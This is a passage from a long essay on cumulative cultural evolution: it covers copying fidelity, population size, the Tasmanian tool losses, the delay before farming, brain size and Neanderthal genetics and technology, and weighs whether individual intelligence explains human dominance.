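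The researchers varied the four chances and measured the number, complexity and usefulness of the skills that resulted. The loss rate accounted for 75 percent of the variation in a combined score. The rate of combining skills accounted for 30 percent when considered alone, and the rate of inventing basic skills had no significant effect. Culture accumulated only when losses made up at most half of all events, and accumulation rose sharply as the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

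The simulation's set-up determines where this threshold falls. In every 100 events, a group with a loss rate of 0.6 loses 60 skills and gains at most 40, while a group with a loss rate of 0.4 loses 40 and can gain up to 60. The simulation therefore supports the claim that keeping skills matters more than inventing them from scratch, but it cannot show that any real species was near the threshold. Lewis and Laland used the loss rate as a stand-in for fidelity, and noted that nobody had measured typical fidelity in different species.

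Even at a low loss rate, runaway growth also depended on how groups gained new skills. In one comparison, Lewis and Laland assumed that events happen more often when a group has more skills. At a loss rate of 0.4, the number of skills then grew exponentially if groups mostly combined and modified existing skills, but levelled off if they relied more on inventing basic ones.

### Population size and the losses in Tasmania

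Henrich's model adds the size of the population. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most learners fall short, typically by an amount a, but their results vary, and b measures the spread. A few learners do better than their teacher through luck or experiment, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person. The average skill changes in each generation by

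−a + b(0.577 + ln N),

where N is the number of people who learn from each other and ln is the natural logarithm. Skill improves only if N is greater than N* = e^(a/b − 0.577). The ratio a/b measures how hard the skill is to copy. The table gives the changes in units of b.

| Difficulty (a/b) | Learners needed (N*) | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 620 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
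| 8 | About 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | About 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 1,000, the easiest of these skills would keep improving, but the middle one would start to decline. Henrich thinks something like this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia 10,000 to 12,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool among remains from 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool among remains from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanished about 3,500 years ago. Henrich believes the islanders also stopped fishing and making warm sewn clothing, while their stone tools, which were easier to copy, became somewhat finer.

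Other archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth the effort. Some also doubt that they ever fished much, because the fish bones at old sites may come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder but otherwise similar place and had bows, nets, sewn clothing and paddled canoes. They were also at least twice as numerous and kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

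Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject the model and its predictions in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that simulations in which people copy only their parents, or only the majority, show no link between population size and skill. They add that a shrinking group need not change to simpler methods. For example, people who become worse at net fishing can practise more, accept a smaller catch or trade.

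In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that the original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If children on average match the parent they copy, and only a tenth of learning comes from copying the best person, skill changes a tenth as fast but the critical population size stays the same. Henrich and colleagues also cite evidence that foragers learn from outstanding hunters after learning from their parents. They say studies that find no effect of population size count the wrong people, because the theory is about everyone who shares information, including people in neighbouring groups.

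This answers the objection about parents, as long as some people copy the most skilled. But nobody can count the people who shared information in a prehistoric population, so the theory is hard to test against archaeological evidence. The reply leaves the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. Evidence from one island cannot show whether the number of learners mattered more than other effects of isolation.

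Experiments give the general idea better support. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people to design arrowheads and fishing nets on a computer, and the larger groups were better at keeping and improving both skills. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews similar studies and reports that teaching, language and larger groups all help, but so does splitting a group into partly connected subgroups. People in these experiments sometimes improved a device without understanding it. In one, a chain of people made a wheel roll faster but understood the physics no better by the end.

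Nobody in the Tasmanian dispute attributes the simpler tools to a change in the brain. If Henrich is right, people with the same mental abilities can have very different technology, which weakens the case for attributing human power to individual intelligence.

### When a sharp threshold appears

Whether better copying brings a sudden change depends on where new skills come from. Suppose a group invents two skills from scratch in each generation, and each skill passes from one generation to the next with probability p. If p is 0.90, a skill lasts 10 generations on average, so the group ends up with about 20 skills. If p is 0.95, it ends up with about 40. The gain is large, but there is no threshold at which the number of skills suddenly jumps.

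Now suppose that new skills come only from old ones, and that each skill has a 7 percent chance per generation of giving rise to another. The same small improvement in fidelity then turns decline into unlimited growth. At a fidelity of 0.90, the group loses 10 percent of its skills each generation and gains 7 percent, so its culture shrinks. At 0.95, it loses 5 percent and gains 7 percent, so its culture grows by 2 percent per generation and doubles about every 35 generations.

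This calculation assumes that people copy complicated skills as accurately as simple ones. Enquist and colleagues' condition can show what happens if they do not. Suppose each learner has ten teachers and must copy every step of a skill correctly from one of them. With an accuracy of 90 percent per step, the group can keep skills of up to 21 steps, since 0.9^21 × 10 is just above one. At 95 percent the limit is 44 steps, and at 99 percent it is 229. The length of the longest skill the group can keep therefore rises smoothly with accuracy, even though each skill is lost below a sharp accuracy threshold.

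Henrich's equation sets a similar limit on the difficulty of the skills a population can improve. Making the population ten times as large raises the highest difficulty ratio it can handle by ln 10, or about 2.3. Alex Mesoudi found in 2011 that accumulation also slows if each generation must spend more of its life learning what others already know.

Runaway growth therefore requires people to build new skills from old ones and to keep copying accurately as skills become harder. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* points out that people have invented ways to copy more accurately, such as breaking a task into simpler steps, teaching underlying principles and, later, formal schooling. If teaching improves as knowledge grows, the ceiling can keep rising without any change in the brain.

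### Why accurate copying is rare

Few species have evolved accurate copying, even though it is very useful. In *Why Culture Is Common, but Cultural Evolution Is Rare* (1996), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argue that this is because the ability to learn complicated skills by watching others brings little benefit until others have such skills.

Suppose an animal can reach level 3 of a craft alone, each level brings 1 percent more offspring, and the brain tissue for accurate copying reduces offspring by 4 percent. The first accurate copier is surrounded by animals at level 3, which it could have reached by itself, so it loses the 4 percent and gains almost nothing. If most of the group were accurate copiers, and generations of them had raised the craft to level 20, a copier would gain 17 percent for the same 4 percent loss. Natural selection would then maintain the ability, but it would not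 have favoured the first animals to have it.

Biologists call such an obstacle a fitness valley, because a lineage must become less fit before it can become fitter. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, the valley was shallower if the animals already learned a good deal from each other, and large brains and social learning then evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity was above 0.85. If most animals started out learning alone, fidelity had to be almost perfect for them to evolve. According to the paper, its assumptions were biased against social learning, so the exact figures may be too high.

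*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) finds that accurate copying evolves when learning alone is burdensome and infrequent, and that it is more robust when skills are simple and problems are easy. But complicated skills need accurate copying the most.

Humans may have evolved more accurate copying because an ability useful for something else also improved it. Shared intentionality, for instance, could have helped immediately in joint hunting. As with language, close relatives with the same mutation could also have benefited before the ability was common. In either case, the absence of much accumulation in other apes would not mean that it requires a large biological change, because even a small change can fail to spread if the first animals to have it gain nothing.

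### What other animals can accumulate

In a 2012 experiment, Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of nursery-school children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the last and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. No capuchin reached it in 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children who did best had received more instruction, copied others more and been given more rewards by other children. The chimpanzees and capuchins did little teaching, copying or sharing.

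The children had adults' instructions and language to help them, and humans had designed the box. The experiment still shows that the children kept and built on each other's progress, while the animals mostly stayed at the first stage even when some of them had gone further.

Some researchers, including Claudio Tennie, think that apes pick up only behaviours they could have invented themselves. Two experiments published in 2024 challenge this. In one, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that released peanuts if the animal fetched a ball, held open a drawer, put the ball inside and closed the drawer. None solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the method over the next three months.

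Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box in which a bee had to push one tab aside before a second would give access to sugar. Colonies without a trained bee never opened it in up to 24 days. The researchers could train bees only by temporarily rewarding the first step, but five of 15 untrained bees then learned the whole sequence from a trained one without that reward.

In both studies, animals learned something that none of their companions had invented, but humans supplied the solution and the animals did not improve on it. Cumulative culture requires both copying what one could not have invented and adding to it, and these experiments tested only the copying.

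Some animal behaviors do improve as they are passed on. When researchers repeatedly replaced one bird in a pair of homing pigeons with an inexperienced one, the routes became more direct over the generations. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduces this improvement in a simulation without any sophisticated thought or communication. Nicolas Claidière and colleagues had baboons reproduce patterns of squares, with each animal copying the previous one's answers, and the patterns became more regular and easier to copy. Their paper, *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, raises the possibility that accumulation comes from social transmission itself and does not require special mental abilities.

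Evidence from wild chimpanzees fits Henrich's view of population size. In 2024, Cassandra Gunasekaram, Andrea Migliano and colleagues compared genetic links between chimpanzee populations with the tools used at 35 sites. Populations that migration had connected over the past several thousand years were more likely to share complex sets of tools, such as a stout stick for digging to a termite nest and a thin, brush-tipped stem for then fishing the insects out. The pattern was weaker for simple tools. Females move between communities when they mature and may carry skills with them, though a correlation between genes and tools cannot prove this.

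Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman concluded in 2024 that human culture is unique in being open-ended. In their view, other species also have cumulative culture, in which a behaviour improves over generations, but the improvement soon stops. Pigeons, for example, can refine a route only until it is nearly straight. Morgan and Feldman suggest that humans escape such limits partly because people can plan long sequences of actions with goals nested inside other goals, which resembles recursion in language.

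The ceiling described above could produce the same pattern. A species that copies poorly could accumulate simple skills and then stop, while one that copies well could go much further. The human advantage would then be a matter of degree at any one time, though the results would be very different after thousands of generations. This possibility weakens Vinding's description of cumulative innovation as a zero-to-one difference.

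### When accumulation began

Stone tools offer the longest record of human skill. Lewis and Laland date the first use of sharp flakes to about 3.4 million years ago and the hand axes of *Homo erectus* to about 1.8 million years ago. They report that many archaeologists thought the makers of these hand axes already benefited strongly from cumulative culture.

In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make stone tools from 57 sites across 3.3 million years. For comparison, tools made by other primates, by beginners and by random flaking take between one and six steps. Until 1.8 million years ago, all the tools from the sites fell within that range. From then until about 600,000 years ago they took four to seven steps, and after that between five and 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that people probably began to rely on cumulative culture around 600,000 years ago.

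Accumulation probably began by that date and may have begun earlier. Their method can detect it only after tools become too complicated for one person to invent, and it does not count skill with wood, skins or food. It also does not measure how hard each step is, although shaping a symmetrical hand axe takes more practice than striking off a few flakes. However, untrained people have reinvented the earliest flaking techniques on their own, so the oldest tools are weak evidence of accumulation.

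Accumulation therefore probably began at least 300,000 years before anatomically modern humans appeared, among archaic humans with large brains. A culture growing by 2 percent per generation would have a thousand times as many skills after about 350 generations, or roughly 9,000 years. Stone toolmaking took hundreds of thousands of years to reach 18 steps. Steps and skills are different measures, but the slow growth in toolmaking looks more like a gradually rising limit than runaway growth from the start.

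## The delay between modern bodies and human dominance

Stone tools improved slowly before anatomically modern humans appeared, and human power kept growing slowly long afterwards. People had brains as large as ours for about 250,000 years before they spread permanently beyond Africa, and for nearly 290,000 years before they began farming. Anyone defending step 3 of the argument, which attributes human dominance to individual intelligence, has to explain this delay.

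### From the first fossils to industry

| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| About 300,000 | People with modern faces and teeth live at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco; hominins in Kenya collect pigments |
| 210,000 and 177,000 | Early groups reach Europe and south-western Asia |
| At least 142,000 | People in Morocco make shell beads |
| About 75,000 | People in South Africa engrave patterns on ochre, a red pigment |
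| 70,000 | People begin to use a wider range of habitats within Africa |
| 50,000 | The main spread out of Africa begins |
| 50,000 to 40,000 | Australia loses most of its large animals |
| 46,000 | People live in southern Europe |
| 32,000 | People live in the far north |
| 16,000 or earlier | People reach North America |
| 13,000 to 10,000 | The Americas lose most of their large animals |
| 12,000 | Farming begins |
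| 250 | Industry begins |

*Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, 2018) gives the date for Jebel Irhoud, and *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* gives most of the dates for the spread. Archaeologists dispute some of these dates. For example, footprints in New Mexico may be more than 20,000 years old. Nobody knows which hominins collected the Kenyan pigments, because the site has no fossils from that time.

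*The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* dates the start of the Holocene, the present warm period, to about 12,000 years ago. Farming began around then, so people have farmed for 4 percent of our species' 300,000-year history, and industry has existed for less than a tenth of 1 percent of it.

The early groups outside Africa left no detectable ancestry in people living there today. Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, asked what had changed by the time of the later, successful spread. They matched 479 dated layers from African archaeological sites, covering the last 120,000 years, to reconstructions of the climate and vegetation there at the time. They then compared a model in which people kept to the same range of conditions throughout, so that only the climate changed where they could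 live, with one in which that range could change.

The second model clearly fitted better in 91 of 100 runs. From about 70,000 years ago, people made more use of forests and deserts, and the expansion peaked about 50,000 years ago. A second expansion began about 29,000 years ago and eventually took people into every African region and ecosystem. Older layers survive less often, so the researchers sampled the same number of layers from each period. Their data do not cover the first 180,000 years of our species.

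Humans probably gained power over other species before they farmed. According to Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky's 2006 count, Australia lost about 88 percent of its genera of large animals (those over 44 kilograms), South America 83 percent and North America 72 percent. Africa, where animals had evolved alongside hominins, lost about a fifth. Some researchers blame the changing climate, especially in the Americas, where the losses came as the ice age ended. But many of these animals had survived earlier changes in climate, and New Zealand's moa, large flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of people's arrival. If hunting and burning caused most of the losses, humans began to dominate ecosystems some 50,000 years ago, at least outside Africa. That shortens the delay, but five-sixths of our species' history still came earlier.

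### Humans and apes by number and weight

Nobody counted people or chimpanzees for most of this period, and the first two human figures in the table are guesses.

| Date | Humans | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 years ago | A few hundred thousand | Unknown |
| 12,000 years ago | 1 to 10 million | Unknown |
| 2,000 years ago | 200 to 300 million | Unknown |
| 1800 | 1 billion | Unknown |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | Perhaps a million (a guess) |
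| Today | Over 8 billion | 170,000 to 300,000 |

Chimpanzees may once have outnumbered humans. They are more genetically diverse than humans, which suggests that their ancestors had larger breeding populations over the long run, although diversity cannot show how many were alive at any one date. Today there are well under a million other great apes in total, and more than 8,000 people for each of them.

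Humans and domestic mammals also outweigh wild mammals. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that livestock make up 60 percent of the carbon in all living mammals, humans 36 percent and wild mammals 4 percent. A 2023 estimate from the same laboratory puts humans and domestic mammals at about 94 percent of total mammal weight.

### Late changes in the brain

One explanation of the delay is that the first anatomically modern humans did not yet have fully modern brains. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz used scans to reconstruct the inside of 20 fossil skulls of our species. The oldest held about 1,400 cubic centimetres, well within today's range, but they were long and low, like Neanderthal skulls. The skulls became rounder over time, and only those less than 35,000 years old are shaped like those of living people. Most of the change was in the parietal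 lobes, which help with planning and spatial tasks, and the cerebellum.

If the rounder shape reflects better wiring, the delay does not count against step 3, because the early brains differed from ours. The dates also roughly match the expansion in Africa. But the change was gradual, and skull shape is only indirect evidence of how a brain works. Every living population also has the rounder shape. As with a late origin for language, the change must therefore have spread between long-separated populations through interbreeding or happened more than once.

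Ancient DNA allows a more direct test of recent change. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, looking for gene variants that became steadily more or less common beyond what migration and chance would explain. They found 479 places in the genome under strong selection, and reported that variants that now predict better cognitive performance became more common over the past 10,000 years. They caution that researchers measured the variants' effects in industrialized societies, so it is unclear which traits selection favoured in the past. The strongest signals were concentrated in blood, immune and inflammatory traits, with no clear excess in mental or behavioural traits.

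Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, studied 7,244 people from five regions. The 31 signals of selection they found mostly involve diet, skin colour and immunity, although their method would miss much weak selection. They also warn that differences in ancestry can look like selection on traits that many genes influence.

Selection during the past 10,000 years came too late to explain the start of farming. People also began farming independently in the Near East, China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea, and some of these populations had been separate for more than 40,000 years. A mutation confined to one of them cannot have caused farming in all of them. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* reports that genetic scores related to cognition stagnated or fell slightly in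 Europe before farming.

### Whether human brains have shrunk

Some anthropologists think human brains have become smaller since farming began. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the decrease to about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by others, so natural selection no longer favoured large brains as strongly, given how much energy they use.

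Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, averaged the brain sizes of the same team's modern human skulls by century and found no change over 300,000 years. They pointed out that only 23 skulls dated from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, while 578 of the 987 skulls in the whole study, which included much older hominins, came from the most recent century.

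DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that averaging by century gives a single skull as much weight as hundreds. Their 136 skulls of our species from more than 11,700 years ago averaged 1,458 cubic centimetres, while recent skulls averaged 1,304. Weighting the recent figure by each continent's population raised it to about 1,330, leaving a gap of roughly 130. For nearly 90 years, other researchers have reported similar decreases, so some shrinkage is likely, although its date is uncertain and smaller bodies may explain part of it.

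Brain size correlates only weakly with IQ among living people, and a difference of 130 cubic centimetres corresponds to only about four IQ points. Technology advanced fastest while brains stayed the same size or shrank, so growth in brain size cannot explain the rise of farming and industry.

### Culture, numbers and contact

Hallett and colleagues doubt that a sudden mental or technical breakthrough caused people to expand into new habitats. Complex weapons and symbolic objects were already old by then, and innovations in Africa had often appeared in short bursts separated by long periods with little change. No single new tool spread across the continent just before people left it. This pattern fits a slow accumulation of knowledge in which groups often lose what they have learned.

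Small populations could have made such losses more common, as Henrich's model of critical population size predicts. Contact between groups would have helped preserve skills. *A dispersal of Homo sapiens from southern to eastern Africa* uses DNA that people inherit only from their mothers to trace a movement soon after 70,000 years ago. Most of the evidence of symbolic behaviour and complex technology from before then comes from the southern coast, but the population that later spread over the world grew in the east. The migrants could have brought skills with them, but the genetic evidence cannot show that they did.

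Andrea Manica, one of Hallett's co-authors, told The New York Times (2025) that the expansion reflects "a more connected species" whose ideas travelled further. The study did not measure contact between groups. It cautions that people can use more habitats without becoming more numerous, particularly in deserts, which support few people.

Small populations would also have had fewer inventors. The Population Reference Bureau estimated in 2022 that about 117 billion people had ever been born, only about 9 billion of them before 8000 BCE. So the first 96 percent of human history contains roughly 8 percent of human births. These totals depend on guesses about early populations and birth rates, but even a threefold error would leave most births in the farming era.

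### Climate before farming

Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was impossible during the last ice age. Ice cores from Greenland record temperature swings of several degrees within decades, too fast for people to develop reliable crops. The air also held about a third less carbon dioxide than in the early Holocene, so plants grew less well. When the climate became warmer and steadier, people in several unconnected regions began farming within a few thousand years of each other. This timing is the best evidence for the explanation, because separate cultures would be unlikely to start farming so close together by chance.

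Yet people with modern-sized brains had lived through an earlier period of favorable climate without farming. *150,000-year palaeoclimate record from northern Ethiopia supports early, multiple dispersals* describes lake sediments that indicate a stable, wet period from about 125,000 to 93,000 years ago, longer than the whole Holocene. Part of this period was also warm worldwide, with carbon dioxide close to Holocene levels. A better climate may have been necessary for farming, but people probably also needed more accumulated knowledge of plants, or a population too large to live by foraging.

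Climate explains the earlier expansion less well. When Hallett and colleagues let the climate vary but kept the range of conditions people could tolerate fixed, their model did not reproduce the expansion.

### The delay and step 3

The delay shows that a brain of modern size was not enough to bring dominance quickly, though it may still have been necessary. Chimpanzees lived through the same climate changes as humans, and stone tools from Ivory Coast suggest that chimpanzees there were cracking nuts 4,300 years ago much as they do now. Humans 200,000 years ago may have been far more capable than chimpanzees and still have had little more power over the natural world.

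A defender of step 3 can also say that growth from a small base looks slow at first. If a group's knowledge doubles every 15,000 years, it will be about 1,000 times as large after 150,000 years and about a million times as large after 300,000. Halfway through, the group has only a thousandth of its final knowledge, so an archaeologist would see little progress by then even though the growth rate never changed.

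The human population did not grow at a constant rate. If there were 300,000 people 70,000 years ago and 5 million 12,000 years ago, the population doubled about every 14,000 years. It then doubled about every 1,700 years until 2,000 years ago, when there were some 300 million people. In the two centuries or so after 1800, it doubled three times. The first doubling time rests on guesses, but the later acceleration does not. The brain did not change to match, so something else must have made growth faster.

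The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that technological progress depends on population size. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful to everyone, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, which allow the population to grow faster. He found that the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size for most of history. This explains a long, slow start without any late change in the brain. Individual intelligence still matters in this model because it affects how often each person invents something, but its effect on human power depends on how many people share the inventions.

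### Whether general intelligence is an evolutionary success

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether general intelligence has been a success, judging success mainly by how long a lineage survives. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years, or 1,500 times as long as our species. Survivors of mass extinctions tended to have small bodies, varied diets, and unexceptional intelligence. Klotz cites evidence that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction, partly because they have fewer young. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only 10,000 more to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz thinks general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species that uses it.

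Klotz's comparison of ages is uneven because horseshoe crabs are a group of many species, most of them extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is one species. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so our 300,000 years is not a sign of failure. No animal with human-like intelligence lived through the great mass extinctions, so those extinctions can't show whether such intelligence helps a species survive. Klotz accepts that the human record is too short to judge and that his sample of long-lived examples is biased because it excludes lineages that died out.

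Klotz's argument also barely affects the comparison with chimpanzees, because step 2 is about control over other species, and he agrees that humans have it. A species able to destroy itself with nuclear weapons is very powerful, whether or not it survives. Total biomass, his other measure, doesn't capture this control either. Humans make up only about 0.01 percent of the carbon in living things, but they still decide what happens to the forests where chimpanzees live.

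## Neanderthals and other extinct humans as test cases

The long delay before farming suggests that a large brain was not enough to make a species dominant. Neanderthals are a second test. Their brains were as large as ours and they were far closer to us genetically than chimpanzees are, yet they died out within several thousand years after modern humans arrived in Europe. If a slight mental advantage can decide a contest between two species, it may have done so here. Other extinct humans had brains hardly larger than a chimpanzee's, so they help show how much brain size alone explains.

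| Group | Brain volume (cubic centimetres) | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans before farming | 1,458 (average of 136 skulls) | From about 300,000 years ago |
| Neanderthals | About 1,400 | 400,000 to 40,000 years ago |
| Denisovans | 1,420 (one skull) | At least 200,000 to perhaps 40,000 years ago |
| *Homo naledi* | 465 to 610 | Bones between 335,000 and 236,000 years old |
| *Homo floresiensis* | About 420 (one skull) | Bones between 100,000 and 60,000 years old |
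| Chimpanzee | 390 | Living |

### How far apart Neanderthals and modern humans were

*Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* (Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2025) compared ancient genomes of our species with those of three Neanderthals and a Denisovan. The two groups differed at about 1.41 DNA letters per 1,000, roughly a ninth of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Within our species, ancient southern Africans differed from other ancient people at about 1.02 letters per 1,000.

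The Neanderthal line split from ours about 600,000 years ago, but the two groups later interbred. Genetic studies from 2024 suggest that modern humans passed DNA to Neanderthals more than 200,000 years ago and again a little over 100,000 years ago. Leonardo Iasi and colleagues dated the interbreeding that left Neanderthal DNA in living people to between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. That DNA makes up 1 to 2 percent of the genome in most people outside Africa.

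The children of these unions had children of their own, but natural selection later removed much of the Neanderthal DNA. *Modern human changes in regulatory regions implicated in cortical development* cites evidence that this happened in regions that control genes. The loss need not mean that Neanderthal brains worked badly. Neanderthals lived in small populations, where selection is weak, so they would have accumulated many slightly harmful mutations of every kind.

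Neanderthal skulls were long and low, and *Neanderthal-Derived Genetic Variation Shapes Modern Human Cranium and Brain* reports that living people with more Neanderthal variants have slightly more Neanderthal-like skulls. Their brains also differ in the visual cortex and in a groove of the parietal lobe. The study measured brain shape but did not test cognitive ability.

Few protein differences separate all living people from Neanderthals. The usual estimate is about 100 amino acids, but the number keeps falling as geneticists examine more people. Jakobsson and colleagues found 106 sites where 208 people from around the world all had the modern version, but some of the seven best-preserved ancient southern Africans had the archaic version at 13 of them. In *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* (2025), Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues checked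 455,000 British volunteers at 37 sites where all living people were thought to have the modern version. They found carriers of the archaic version at 17, which leaves at most 20 sites where that could be true.

Many of the changes that remain have no obvious link to thought. Jakobsson and colleagues found 79 genes with changes shared by everyone they studied, and an unusually large number of these genes are involved in kidney function. Changes in gene regulation may matter more than changes in proteins, but biologists have tested few of the regulatory ones.

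### Experiments on single changes

The most famous change is in a gene called *TKTL1*. Neanderthals had the amino acid lysine at one position in its protein, where most living people have arginine. Pinson, Xing and colleagues added each version to the developing cortex of mice and ferrets (*Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans*, 2022). Only the modern version increased the number of basal radial glia, the stem cells that divide many times. Human organoids with the Neanderthal version produced fewer of these cells and fewer neurons. Pinson infers that modern humans have more neurons in the frontal lobe than Neanderthals did, but acknowledges that nobody knows how many neurons Neanderthals had (MPI-CBG, *Modern humans generate more brain neurons than Neandertals*).

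Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023), in *Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*, objected that some living people have the Neanderthal version of TKTL1. Pinson, Maricic and colleagues (2023), in *Response to Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*, replied that they already knew this and that such people show no obvious effects. They wrote that whether the change matters to the adult brain is "another question".

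Later evidence supports the critics. Jakobsson and colleagues report that 32 percent of the copies of the gene among the Khoe-San, Indigenous peoples of southern Africa, are the archaic version. They call the modern version a "false positive" in the search for the genetic changes behind modern human minds.

Molz and colleagues found 62 British carriers of the archaic copy. Five had brain scans, and their frontal lobe measurements fell mainly within the middle half of the range for similar people. The gene is on the X chromosome, so men have only one copy. Four of the nine men with the archaic copy in the education comparison had degrees. With so few men, that result is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 14 to 79 percent, so it can rule out only a drastic effect. The Khoe-San figure is stronger evidence. It implies that about a third of Khoe-San men and a tenth of the women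 have no modern copy, so the modern variant cannot be necessary for a modern mind.

*NOVA1*, a gene that affects how cells process the messages from other genes, has had a similar history. Alysson Muotri, one of the critics of the *TKTL1* study, had led a team that found 61 differences between modern and archaic proteins and picked *NOVA1* for testing, according to *Advances in development and application of human organoids*. In 2021 the team reported that human organoids with the archaic version were smaller and rougher than normal. *Unraveling Human Brain Development and Evolution Using Organoid Models* reports that the activity of 277 genes also changed.

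*Efficient high-precision homology-directed repair-dependent genome editing by HDRobust* reports that the organoids had a normal size and shape when the experiment was repeated. The original abnormalities may have come from the gene editing, which cuts the DNA, because the cell can lose part of its DNA while repairing the cut. With the earlier editing procedure, 69 percent of the cell lines ended up with an abnormal number of *NOVA1* copies, compared with 3 percent under the new procedure.

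Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025) put the modern human version of the gene NOVA1 into mice and found changes in their calls (*A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*). Some commentators linked the result to the origin of speech. Molz and colleagues point out that the changes were slight and that nobody has tested the speech of the few living people with the archaic version.

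The evidence on cell division is more consistent. Before a cell divides, it lines up its chromosomes so that each daughter cell gets a full set. In *Longer metaphase and fewer chromosome segregation errors*, Mora-Bermúdez, Kanis and colleagues (2022) gave mice the modern human versions of three proteins involved in this step. The changes in two of them, KIF18a and KNL1, made the stem cells of the cortex spend longer lining up their chromosomes and make fewer mistakes in separating them. Cells in human organoids with the archaic versions made more mistakes. Fewer errors might produce healthier neurons, but the experiments did not measure learning. Molz and colleagues also found a few living people with one archaic copy of *KNL1* and one modern copy.

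Another genetic change in modern humans reduces the activity of the enzyme ADSL. Ju, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The activity and expression of adenylosuccinate lyase were reduced*, found that female mice with the change reached water more readily than their littermates. It is hard to say what that would correspond to in a person.

All these effects are smaller or less certain than those of the older changes. Neanderthals shared *ARHGAP11B* and both human changes to *FOXP2*, as one would expect if most of the growth of the human brain happened before the two lineages split. The experiments are consistent with a modest difference in how Neanderthal and modern human brains developed, but none of them shows a difference in thinking.

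### What Neanderthals made and did

Neanderthals hunted large animals, prepared stone cores so that a single blow would detach a flake of the shape they wanted, and glued stone points to handles with birch tar. Archaeologists once took the tar as proof of careful planning because they thought making it required heating bark without air. In 2019 Patrick Schmidt and colleagues showed that usable tar also collects on stones beside burning bark. In 2023 Schmidt's group examined two pieces of Neanderthal tar from Germany and concluded that their makers had used a more demanding underground method.

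Other finds are harder to explain as lucky accidents:

- **String.** In 2020 Bruce Hardy and colleagues described a fragment of cord, six millimetres long, from a French site more than 40,000 years old. Its maker had twisted three strands of fibre together.
- **Cave structures.** About 176,500 years ago, Neanderthals broke some 400 pieces of stalagmite and arranged them in rings more than 300 metres inside Bruniquel Cave in France. Working there required artificial light. Nobody knows what the rings were for.
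- **Fire-making.** In December 2025 Rob Davis, Nick Ashton and colleagues reported evidence of fire-making about 400,000 years ago at Barnham in England. They found baked clay, hand axes that heat had shattered and two pieces of pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck with flint and is rare in the area. The oldest evidence before this was about 50,000 years old. The site has no human bones, but the team thinks that early Neanderthals lived there.

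Cave art is the most disputed evidence. In 2018 Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues dated mineral crusts over red markings in three Spanish caves to at least 64,000 years ago, about 20,000 years before modern humans are known to have lived there. Critics reply that water can wash uranium out of a crust, which makes it look older than it is. If the dates are right, Neanderthals made signs and hand stencils, but nobody has found a Neanderthal picture of an animal.

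Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal Demise*, checked eleven proposed Neanderthal weaknesses, including poorer language, weapons, diet and social networks. They compared Neanderthals only with modern humans who lived between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago, because later people benefited from later inventions. They found no substantial difference in thinking or technology. This comparison is fairer than the common one between Neanderthal tools and the art of Ice Age Europe, most of which was made after Neanderthals died out. It cannot rule out smaller differences, or differences in skills that leave no trace.

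### Denisovans and the small-brained species

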